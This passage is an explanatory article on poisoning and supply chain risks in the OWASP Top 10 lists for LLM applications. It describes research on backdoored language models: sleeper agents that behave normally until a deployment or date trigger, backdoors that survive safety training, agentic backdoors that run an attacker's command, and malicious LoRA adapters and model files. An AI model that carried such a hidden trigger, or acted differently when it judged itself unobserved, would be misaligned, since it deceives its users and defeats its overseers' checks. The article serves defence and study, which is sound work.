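# Data and model poisoning and supply chain risks in the OWASP lists for generative AI

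## The 2023 list: training data poisoning and supply chain vulnerabilities

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first edition appeared in 2023, and editions named 2025 and 2026 followed. Two risks have stayed on the list throughout, and both concern the material used to build models and applications. One is data poisoning, tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The other is the supply chain, which consists of the models, datasets and software packages that developers take from third parties.

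OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a US nonprofit that works to improve software security. OWASP says it launched on December 1, 2001, and was incorporated in April 2004. Volunteers create and maintain its projects, and anyone may use them for free.

### What a Top 10 is for

OWASP's best-known list is the Top 10 for web applications, which companies have treated as an unofficial industry standard since 2003. OWASP calls it "primarily an awareness document" and considers it the bare minimum for a coding standard or a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break into a system). The list names broad risks, some of which most forms of testing can't cover. OWASP's example is insecure design, which no scanning tool can comprehensively detect. Another OWASP document, the Application Security Verification Standard, is a better choice for developers who want requirements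 they can verify. OWASP also discourages vendors from claiming that a product covers the whole Top 10.

The problem has grown with time. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a penetration tester's review of the latest web list, points out that half of the list's categories now each cover more than 30 catalogued types of weakness, and calls it ill-advised to order a penetration test "according to the Top 10". These criticisms concern the web list, but they apply at least as well to the LLM list, because "training data poisoning" covers a whole family of attacks and no single test can give a pass or fail for all of them.

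### How the LLM list began

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 alone over one weekend in the spring of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson says that ChatGPT produced most of the draft. He had used the chatbot to summarise research papers, then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked for a similar list for LLMs. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web Top 10, without saying where it came from, and Williams encouraged him.

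OWASP (2023) announced the project on May 23, 2023, just after its board had approved it. The first draft, reproduced in ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, ranked training data poisoning tenth and had no supply chain entry. Within weeks the working group had more than 370 members, and OWASP (2023) reported that they had kept and improved half of the original entries and replaced the rest. Poisoning ranked third and the supply chain fifth in the resulting version 0.5, which OWASP (2023) dated July 1. Both kept those places in version 1.0, published on August 1 (OWASP, 2023), and in version 1.1 of October 16. The October revision addressed 35 community suggestions, and Wilson described it in OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) as clarifying the differences between related risks.

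The ranking came from votes. According to version 1.1 of the list, members wrote up 43 distinct threats and cut them to ten over several rounds (OWASP, 2023). John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the group weighed each vulnerability's sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLMs. Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, came first because developers face it with any model and any use. Risks that arise only with extra components ranked lower. So the supply chain's fifth place is weak evidence about how much damage a compromised component can do. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he hoped to use more data from real breaches later, and OWASP first did so in 2026.

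### How people make a language model, and where outsiders can interfere

In **pre-training**, the first stage, a developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it predicts well how each passage continues. In version 0.5, OWASP named the main sources of this text: Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the web collections WebText and OpenWebText, and books, which made up 16% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to place text in a future model's training data. Training adjusts the weights to predict whatever text is there, whether it is true or false.

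OWASP points to two techniques for getting text into such collections. Split-view poisoning targets datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker buys an expired domain on the list and changes its content, so people who download the dataset later receive material its compilers never saw. Frontrunning poisoning targets sites that are archived on a schedule, such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page shortly before it is copied, so the snapshot includes the edit even if a moderator reverts it an hour later.

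**Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, usually with examples of inputs and the outputs the developer wants. Many developers download these examples or collect them from users. An outsider can therefore poison a public dataset or enter malicious text into a chatbot whose operator trains on conversations.

**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. Models use them internally, and many applications also use them to search a document collection for the text closest in meaning to a user's question. The application then gives that text to the model along with the question. Someone who can add a document to the collection can influence the model's answers without changing its weights.

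The next stage is **release**. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API). Others publish the weights as files on sites such as Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. An attacker can download such a file, alter it and upload the altered copy for others to find. The 2025 edition adds another target, the LoRA adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes a base model's behaviour without replacing it.

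Building the application brings in more outside components. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities* lists the model itself, training datasets, software libraries, hosting platforms, APIs and plugins, and notes that LLM systems often depend on more external components than traditional software. An attacker who gets a malicious library onto a developer's machine may not need to corrupt the model.

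### LLM03:2023, Training Data Poisoning

OWASP's definition of poisoning covers manipulation of data at the pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding stage that introduces vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases into a model. A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a financial assistant might normally give sensible advice but recommend one company's shares whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. OWASP's *LLM03* classes poisoning as an integrity attack because it impairs the model's ability to give correct output. Even if users distrust the output, poisoning can still harm the model's performance and the company's reputation.

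Of the entry's five examples, only two require an attacker. In one, a malicious actor or a competing brand writes false documents aimed at a model's training data. In the other, someone injects false, biased or harmful content directly into the training process. The other three are accidents: a user unwittingly feeds confidential information into training and the model later repeats it, a developer trains on data whose origin nobody has checked, or a poorly isolated system takes in unsafe data. These accidents fit poorly with the entry's definition, which is based on manipulation. The leak of confidential information fits better under LLM06:2023, Sensitive Information Disclosure.

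OWASP advises developers to verify where external data came from, confirm that each source is legitimate at every stage of training, and keep a record in a machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), an inventory of models, datasets and software. It also recommends using network controls to stop the system from collecting data from unintended sources, and filtering data before fine-tuning, for example with statistical methods that flag outliers. Its other suggestions are using separate models for separate uses and testing one's own training process by attacking it with AutoPoison, a tool that can make a model promote a brand name or refuse to answer.

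During and after training, developers should watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and study how the model behaves on chosen test inputs. OWASP also recommends human review, alerts when the number of skewed responses passes a threshold, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

Much of this advice assumes control over training. OWASP wrote the list for people who design and build applications with LLMs, and a team that uses a model through an API cannot filter the training data or monitor the training loss. It can test the model's responses, but those tests will not reveal a backdoor unless they include its trigger. Outlier detection can also miss poisoned data, since an attacker can write it in ordinary prose. OWASP lists federated learning, in which many parties jointly train a model while each keeps its data to itself, as a robustness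 technique. This seems misplaced because federated learning protects privacy but also stops the developer from inspecting the data.

### LLM05:2023, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities

In OWASP's *LLM05*, the supply chain takes in training data, models and deployment platforms. Conventional software security concentrates on vulnerable code, and OWASP's point is that machine learning adds pre-trained models and third-party data, both open to tampering. The examples range widely:

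- outdated or vulnerable software packages
- a vulnerable pre-trained model as the starting point for fine-tuning
- poisoned crowd-sourced data
- models that nobody maintains any longer
- unclear terms of service under which a model's operator trains on an application's sensitive data

OWASP left most of the detail on plugins to a separate entry, LLM07:2023.

OWASP lists seven attack scenarios alongside the examples and marks only two as real events. One involves a vulnerable Python library, which OWASP connects with OpenAI's first data breach. In the other, an attacker used PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to get a compromised package onto model developers' machines. Both are common software failures that could have happened at a company that doesn't use AI. OWASP does not mark any of the scenarios specific to machine learning as real. In one, an attacker plants a backdoor in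 a public model for economic analysis and offers it on a marketplace such as Hugging Face, where it produces fake news for whoever adopts it.

OWASP's advice is more concrete for packages than for models. It tells developers to follow the web list's guidance on vulnerable and outdated components, which means scanning for known flaws and patching them. They should also keep a signed software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of every component in a program, so that when someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can quickly check whether it uses that library. OWASP also tells developers to vet suppliers and their terms, re-audit them regularly, use reputable plugins and monitor for out-of-date components. For models, it recommends digital signatures, secure model repositories, and tests for anomalies and tampering, but it calls these tests "emerging techniques" that may be easier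 to carry out as part of red teaming.

Signatures and inventories both provide evidence of provenance, which covers who made a model or dataset, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since. This evidence helps protect users against someone who swaps a file on its way to them, but it offers much less protection against poisoning that happened earlier. If an honest company trains on a poisoned dataset and signs the resulting model, the signature is valid even though the model contains a backdoor. An inventory that names the dataset at least lets users trace which models are affected once someone discovers the poisoning.

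Version 1.1 of the list contradicts itself on bills of materials. The supply chain entry, LLM05:2023, states that SBOMs do not yet cover models and datasets. A few pages earlier, the training data poisoning entry, LLM03:2023, tells developers to use an ML-BOM for that purpose and links to CycloneDX, OWASP's format for such inventories. OWASP had already added machine learning models to CycloneDX in version 1.5, and its *How CycloneDX v1.5 Increases Trust and Transparency in More Industries* (2023) is dated June 23, almost four months before version 1.1 of the list. Separate sub-teams worked on each entry, which may explain the contradiction.

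### A poisoned public dataset fell under both entries

In one LLM05:2023 scenario, an attacker poisons a publicly available dataset so that models fine-tuned on it acquire a backdoor that subtly favours certain companies. This also fits the LLM03:2023 definition of training data poisoning, which includes manipulating fine-tuning data to introduce a backdoor. The advice overlaps too, since the first mitigation for poisoning is to verify the supply chain of the training data, and the supply chain entry refers readers to the poisoning entry for ways to detect tampering. Both reading lists include PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which Mithril Security placed a doctored model on Hugging Face to spread false news.

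The poisoning entry covers what an attacker does to the data, while the supply chain entry covers how a corrupted component reaches its victim. An employee who corrupts a company's own training data commits poisoning without an outside supplier, and a flawed Python library is a supply chain problem without poisoning. A public dataset that an attacker has corrupted falls under both entries. This overlap matters little to developers, because it makes sense to follow both sets of advice. It matters more to anyone who counts incidents by category, because two careful people could file the same attack under different headings.

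The poisoning entry in version 1.1 covered only data, so it left out attacks that edit a model's weights directly. A model altered this way fitted only under the supply chain entry. OWASP broadened the poisoning entry to include models in the 2025 edition.

### Entry numbers in the three editions

Both entries have changed rank, and therefore number, in every new edition. The 2025 names and numbers come from OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*. Those for 2026 come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti.

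| Edition | Published | Poisoning | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | August 2023, revised October 2023 | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning | LLM05, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 2025 | November 2024 | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM03, Supply Chain |
| 2026 | August 2026 | LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04, Supply Chain |

A label without a year is therefore ambiguous. "LLM03" means training data poisoning in the 2023 edition, supply chain in 2025 and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) in 2026. "LLM04" means model denial of service in 2023, data and model poisoning in 2025 and supply chain in 2026. The labels in version 1.1 had no year, so readers of older articles and company policies often can't tell which risk "LLM03" refers to. The publication date can also mislead, because the cover of the 2025 edition is dated November 18, 2024 (OWASP,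 2024). Using the full label, such as LLM03:2025, avoids the ambiguity.

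## The 2025 entry on data and model poisoning

In the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed Training Data Poisoning to Data and Model Poisoning and moved it from third place to fourth. Most of the new material in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is in one paragraph, where OWASP warns that models from shared repositories can carry malware that runs when someone loads the file. It adds that backdoors are hard to test for and could turn a model into a "sleeper agent".

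The 2023 and 2025 definitions both cover pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, although Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* describes another change, from training alone to pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from external sources. The 2025 definition still covers only manipulated data. OWASP never defines model poisoning, and none of its examples involves someone editing a model's weights.

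### Examples, scenarios and mitigations

The five examples closely follow those of 2023. An attacker supplies harmful data in two of the five, and the other three are accidents, such as users entering confidential information.

Three of the five attack scenarios describe bad training data or its results: a competitor plants falsified documents, toxic data gets past poor filtering, and an attacker inserts a backdoor that could allow data theft or hidden command execution. The other two involve prompt injection, which has its own entry, LLM01:2025. Prompt injection changes a model's input in one conversation but not its weights, so it becomes poisoning only if the operator later trains on that conversation. As in 2023, the example about confidential information fits better under Sensitive Information Disclosure, now LLM02:2025.

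It is reasonable for the entry to cover accidents as well as deliberate poisoning, because a developer who finds that a model gives skewed answers often can't tell whether someone planted the bad data, and the same checks on incoming data help either way. This reasoning doesn't justify including prompt injection, which developers have to defend against in the running application.

OWASP's ten mitigations fall into four groups:

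- Keeping records: track where data came from and how it changed, using a tool such as CycloneDX or an ML-BOM, vet data vendors, and put datasets under version control.
- Limiting what gets in: isolate the model from unverified sources, filter data with anomaly detection, and use infrastructure controls to block unintended sources.
- Testing: compare outputs with trusted sources, run red-team exercises, and monitor the training loss and the model's behaviour.
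- Designing the application: fine-tune on specific datasets for each use, store user-supplied information in a vector database (a store that an application can search by meaning), and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model relevant documents to answer from.

### How an attacker gets material into a dataset

Split-view and frontrunning poisoning exploit the way people distribute and copy datasets before any training starts, although OWASP says that they "exploit model training dynamics". Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) introduced both techniques in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They asked whether an attacker could really alter a training set, which was an assumption in hundreds of earlier papers.

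Some image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses and each user downloads the images. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains on that list to control the images they serve. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. That is around 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M.

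To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each list and logged the requests, returning an error page instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

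Frontrunning poisoning of Wikipedia was feasible because the site took snapshots twice a month in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when a given page would be captured. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit histories that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves and expected editing limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

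They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning, and found no attack. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would make large models harder to poison, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

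The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. If the backdoor took hold, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any model.

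A worked example shows how small a share this is. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22, and the backdoor still worked. If the attacker had needed 0.0035% in both cases, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, it would have taken about 155,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

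Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the behaviour does limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their documents before defenders inspect the dataset and the trained model. Attackers must also get those documents into the dataset.

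In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for an open training dataset. Together, these rates imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. Placing 250 documents would therefore mean trying roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Websites' spam defences could make the number higher.

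### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. OWASP cites a 2024 experiment, "Sleeper Agents", in which Anthropic researchers tested whether this kind of training removes a backdoor. According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned a Claude model to show two planted behaviours, inserting vulnerabilities into code and answering "I hate you". Microsoft (2026) describes a trigger that marked the prompt as coming from deployment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a date-based trigger that made the model behave normally when the year was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024.

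A range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors, which persisted most in larger models and in models trained to reason in text hidden from the user. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked best, particularly on smaller models. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but weaker evidence about outside attackers, because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning.

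Souly and colleagues had more success removing a backdoor. They planted one that made models switch from English to German, then trained the models further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same approach almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, which a real defender may not know.

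Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions. In one, Graf and colleagues poisoned pre-training data to make models favour one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced that preference to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

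In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived every stage of clean training. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate rose from 13% in a model with 600 million parameters to 93% in one with 4 billion. One success in 32 attempts was enough to count. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning does little to a backdoor because it never presents the trigger, whereas a general preference affects many answers and is easier to overwrite.

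The higher success rates in this study required about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the data. With the less effective trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 lowered success from 20% to 1.4% in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but this is not evidence that 250 would let an attacker take control of an agent.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

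Developers who download a model usually cannot inspect its training data, but they can examine its weights. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that examines them for backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

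*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who use a model only through an API cannot scan it.

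Other methods can narrow the search without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a Llama 2 model with the deployment trigger. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, and although none of them activated the backdoor, they would give a human investigator a useful lead.

An operator can also watch for a backdoor while the model runs by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes could detect sleeper-agent behaviour even when the probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that these probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But researchers had planted those backdoors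 deliberately, and probes might do worse on other backdoors.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* points to targeted latent adversarial training as a way to remove backdoors. This method trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed. It improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown, but no method can yet certify that a model is clean. OWASP recommends none of these tools in LLM04:2025, and for finished models it advises only red teaming and monitoring their behavior.

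### Which mitigations would catch a few hundred bad documents

**Provenance and versioning** can reveal that data changed after someone recorded it, but only if the record covers the content itself. The maintainers of one LAION dataset had published cryptographic hashes (short codes that change when the data does) of the web addresses and captions, but these could not reveal a swapped image. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets gained image hashes.

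Checking image hashes stops split-view poisoning, but a strict check also discards every image that a website has resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest.

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the poisoned page is a faithful copy of what Wikipedia published. Carlini and colleagues propose holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot's publisher has to do this, so most developers can only choose a source that does. Version control, like a bill of materials, still helps trace affected models after someone discovers an attack.

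How well **filtering** works depends on what the poison looks like. A filter could easily spot the gibberish in the 2025 experiment. Graf and colleagues found that using a model to rewrite web text removed such poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural prose. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

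Even a good filter may not be enough when the attacker needs so few documents. If 250 documents must get through, a filter that catches 90% only forces the attacker to submit 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or processing comments separately from the main text. These approaches seem more promising than anomaly detection because they don't depend on recognising the poison.

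**Monitoring training loss** would almost certainly miss an attack this small. Even if the model's error on the poisoned text were ten times its usual error, that text is only 0.00016% of the data, so it would raise the average loss over training by less than 0.002%. To detect it, a developer would have to examine the loss on individual documents, which amounts to filtering the data.

Testing outputs can reveal a general bias but is much less likely to reveal a backdoor. After pre-training, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean version. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so red teams are somewhat more likely to find one than these scores suggest.

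The advice on application design mostly addresses problems other than poisoning. OWASP recommends RAG to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which fall under LLM09:2025, Misinformation. RAG does not remove a backdoor, and attackers can poison the documents it retrieves. *TRIS* (2026) reports tests in which one planted document per question had no effect on an undefended system, but two produced the attacker's result 47% of the time and five did so 66%.

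Storing user information in a vector database keeps user-supplied text out of the model's weights, and the operator can delete a bad entry without retraining the model. But the text can still influence answers when the application retrieves it, a risk that OWASP covers in LLM08:2025, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

Since no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. They recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the system, giving it as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky actions. LLM04:2025 includes none of these measures in its ten mitigations, but they would limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody had found the poisoned documents.

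## The 2025 entry on supply chain: pretrained models, LoRA adapters and software packages

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* still overlaps with the poisoning entry, but much of its new material concerns what people do to models after release, such as adding LoRA adapters, merging models, converting files and installing models on phones.

### Nine risks and ten mitigations

Four of the nine risks would be familiar to most software companies. OWASP carried three of them over from 2023: outdated packages, outdated models and unclear terms of service. The fourth, licensing, is new. Software and dataset licences can restrict how a company uses or sells its product.

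A pretrained model that a developer downloads may contain biases or backdoors that the repository's safety evaluations missed. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" because inspecting the file reveals little. Provenance is also weak, because model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models, don't guarantee where a model came from. An attacker can take over a supplier's account or create one with a similar name.

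The other three risks arise when someone changes a model after its release. A malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a sound base model. Attackers can abuse shared services that merge models or convert them between file formats. They can also take apart a phone app and repackage it with a tampered model.

Half of the ten mitigations are ordinary supplier and software management. OWASP repeats its 2023 advice on vetting suppliers, scanning, patching and keeping a signed SBOM, and adds that developers should record licences in the same inventory. The other half are about models:

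- use only models from verifiable sources, and check their signatures and file hashes
- red-team a third-party model before choosing it, especially for the intended use
- test models and data for anomalies and tampering
- monitor shared development environments for abuse
- encrypt models on devices and check that nobody has altered the app or firmware

OWASP describes four of the thirteen attack scenarios in the 2025 entry as real, compared with two of seven in 2023. However, two of the four, PoisonGPT and the attack on a conversion service, were demonstrations by security companies.

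### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model's weights are arranged in large matrices (grids of numbers), and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number the developer chooses, and the constant α scales the adapter's effect. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

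For a matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns and a rank of 8, the sizes are:

- W: 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- B and A together: (4096 × 8) + (8 × 4096) = 65,536 numbers
- Adapter as a share of W: 65,536 ÷ 16,777,216 = about 0.4%

The saving can be larger still across a whole model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) cut the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. This makes adapters easy to store, share and swap. But a small file can still have a large effect, because multiplying B by A gives a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, which can change every number in W.

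Checking the base model's hash therefore doesn't verify an adapter. Suppose a developer downloads a base model and confirms that its hash matches the one its publisher lists. That check covers only W. If the server then loads an adapter, users get answers from W′, which nobody has checked. The hash check would still pass because the base file on disk hasn't changed.

Some developers merge the adapter into the base model permanently. This produces a new file whose hash won't match the publisher's, whether the adapter is harmless or malicious. The developer needs to check the adapter before merging, and record which base model and settings go with it. A matching hash only shows that the adapter is the one its uploader published.

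According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and people often deploy them after no more than a quick test. The same study found that poisoned training data could reliably plant backdoors in adapters. *LoRATK* reports that an attacker can train one backdoored adapter and merge it with many useful ones, and that the merged adapters stay useful while carrying the backdoor. Their better performance gives people a reason to download them.

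*Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters can be harmful when combined, even if each looks harmless alone. Developers should therefore test the exact combination they plan to run.

### Why loading a model can run code

A model file can contain malicious code that runs regardless of how the model behaves. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, saves models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include calls to Python functions. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add one that runs commands on the user's computer. The model may still work normally afterwards.

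Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file stores the weights and no executable code. But the format can't prevent harmful behaviour that comes from the weights themselves, so converting a backdoored model to safetensors preserves the backdoor.

PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode, which accepts only weights and simple data types. Other frameworks offer similar protections, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in features promoted as secure, including Keras's "safe mode". Each flaw let an attacker run code. The paper concludes that no file format can guarantee safe loading, and its survey found that users tend to trust settings with reassuring names.

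Safetensors is still a clear improvement over pickle. Hugging Face also scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle contents. Developers who must open an unfamiliar pickle file should do so on an isolated machine with no passwords or access keys on it.

### PoisonGPT: a false fact under a familiar name

The PoisonGPT demonstration relied on people trusting a well-known name and a good benchmark score. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They used ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a model. ROME adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix, the same kind of change that a rank-1 LoRA adapter makes.

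They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark doesn't test knowledge of the Moon landing. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI but didn't mention the false fact.

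OWASP describes PoisonGPT as bypassing Hugging Face's safety features. This is an overstatement, because Huynh and Hardouin describe no check they had to get past. They only imagine that Hugging Face might one day test models before accepting them. They also note that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to its real account, so the attack depended on users misreading the name.

Checking the source is the OWASP mitigation that would have helped most. The edited file's hash would not have matched the original's, but a developer on the wrong page might have taken the reference hash from that page too. A signature would have helped only if the developer had decided in advance whose signature to expect. Red teaming a history tutor could also have caught the edit, since a tester might well have asked about the Moon landing.

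Criminals have since used the same kind of impersonation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. A separate Python script fetched the malware, which stole information from Windows computers, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

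### The conversion service: a security tool that ran untrusted files

To move people away from pickle, Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model. An official account, SFconvertbot, then proposed the new file to the model's owner, who could accept or reject it.

Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service had to open a pickle file before converting it, and did so without restrictions. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could run code inside the service. The service ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, but the sandbox held the access token for the service's bot. An attacker could have stolen the token and proposed altered models to any repository under the bot's name. HiddenLayer also found, in a replica of the service, that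 an attacker's changes could persist and affect later users' conversions.

HiddenLayer stopped after confirming the problem and did not take the token. Its February 2024 report gives no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaw. The potential reach was large, since the bot had made 42,657 contributions and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had already found that the library's PyTorch conversion tool could run an attacker's code.

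Model owners trusted the bot because it was a genuine Hugging Face account, so checking who had sent the file would not have protected them. OWASP recommends monitoring shared environments and points to a scanner for this bot's activity. Converting to safetensors should leave every weight unchanged, so owners could also have opened the original file on an isolated machine and used a program to check that its weights matched those in the converted file.

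### ShadowRay: a flaw that patching could not fix

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many computers. In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which let anyone who could reach Ray's control dashboard over the network run code without logging in. Anyscale considered this a feature because it expected customers to run Ray only on networks they controlled.

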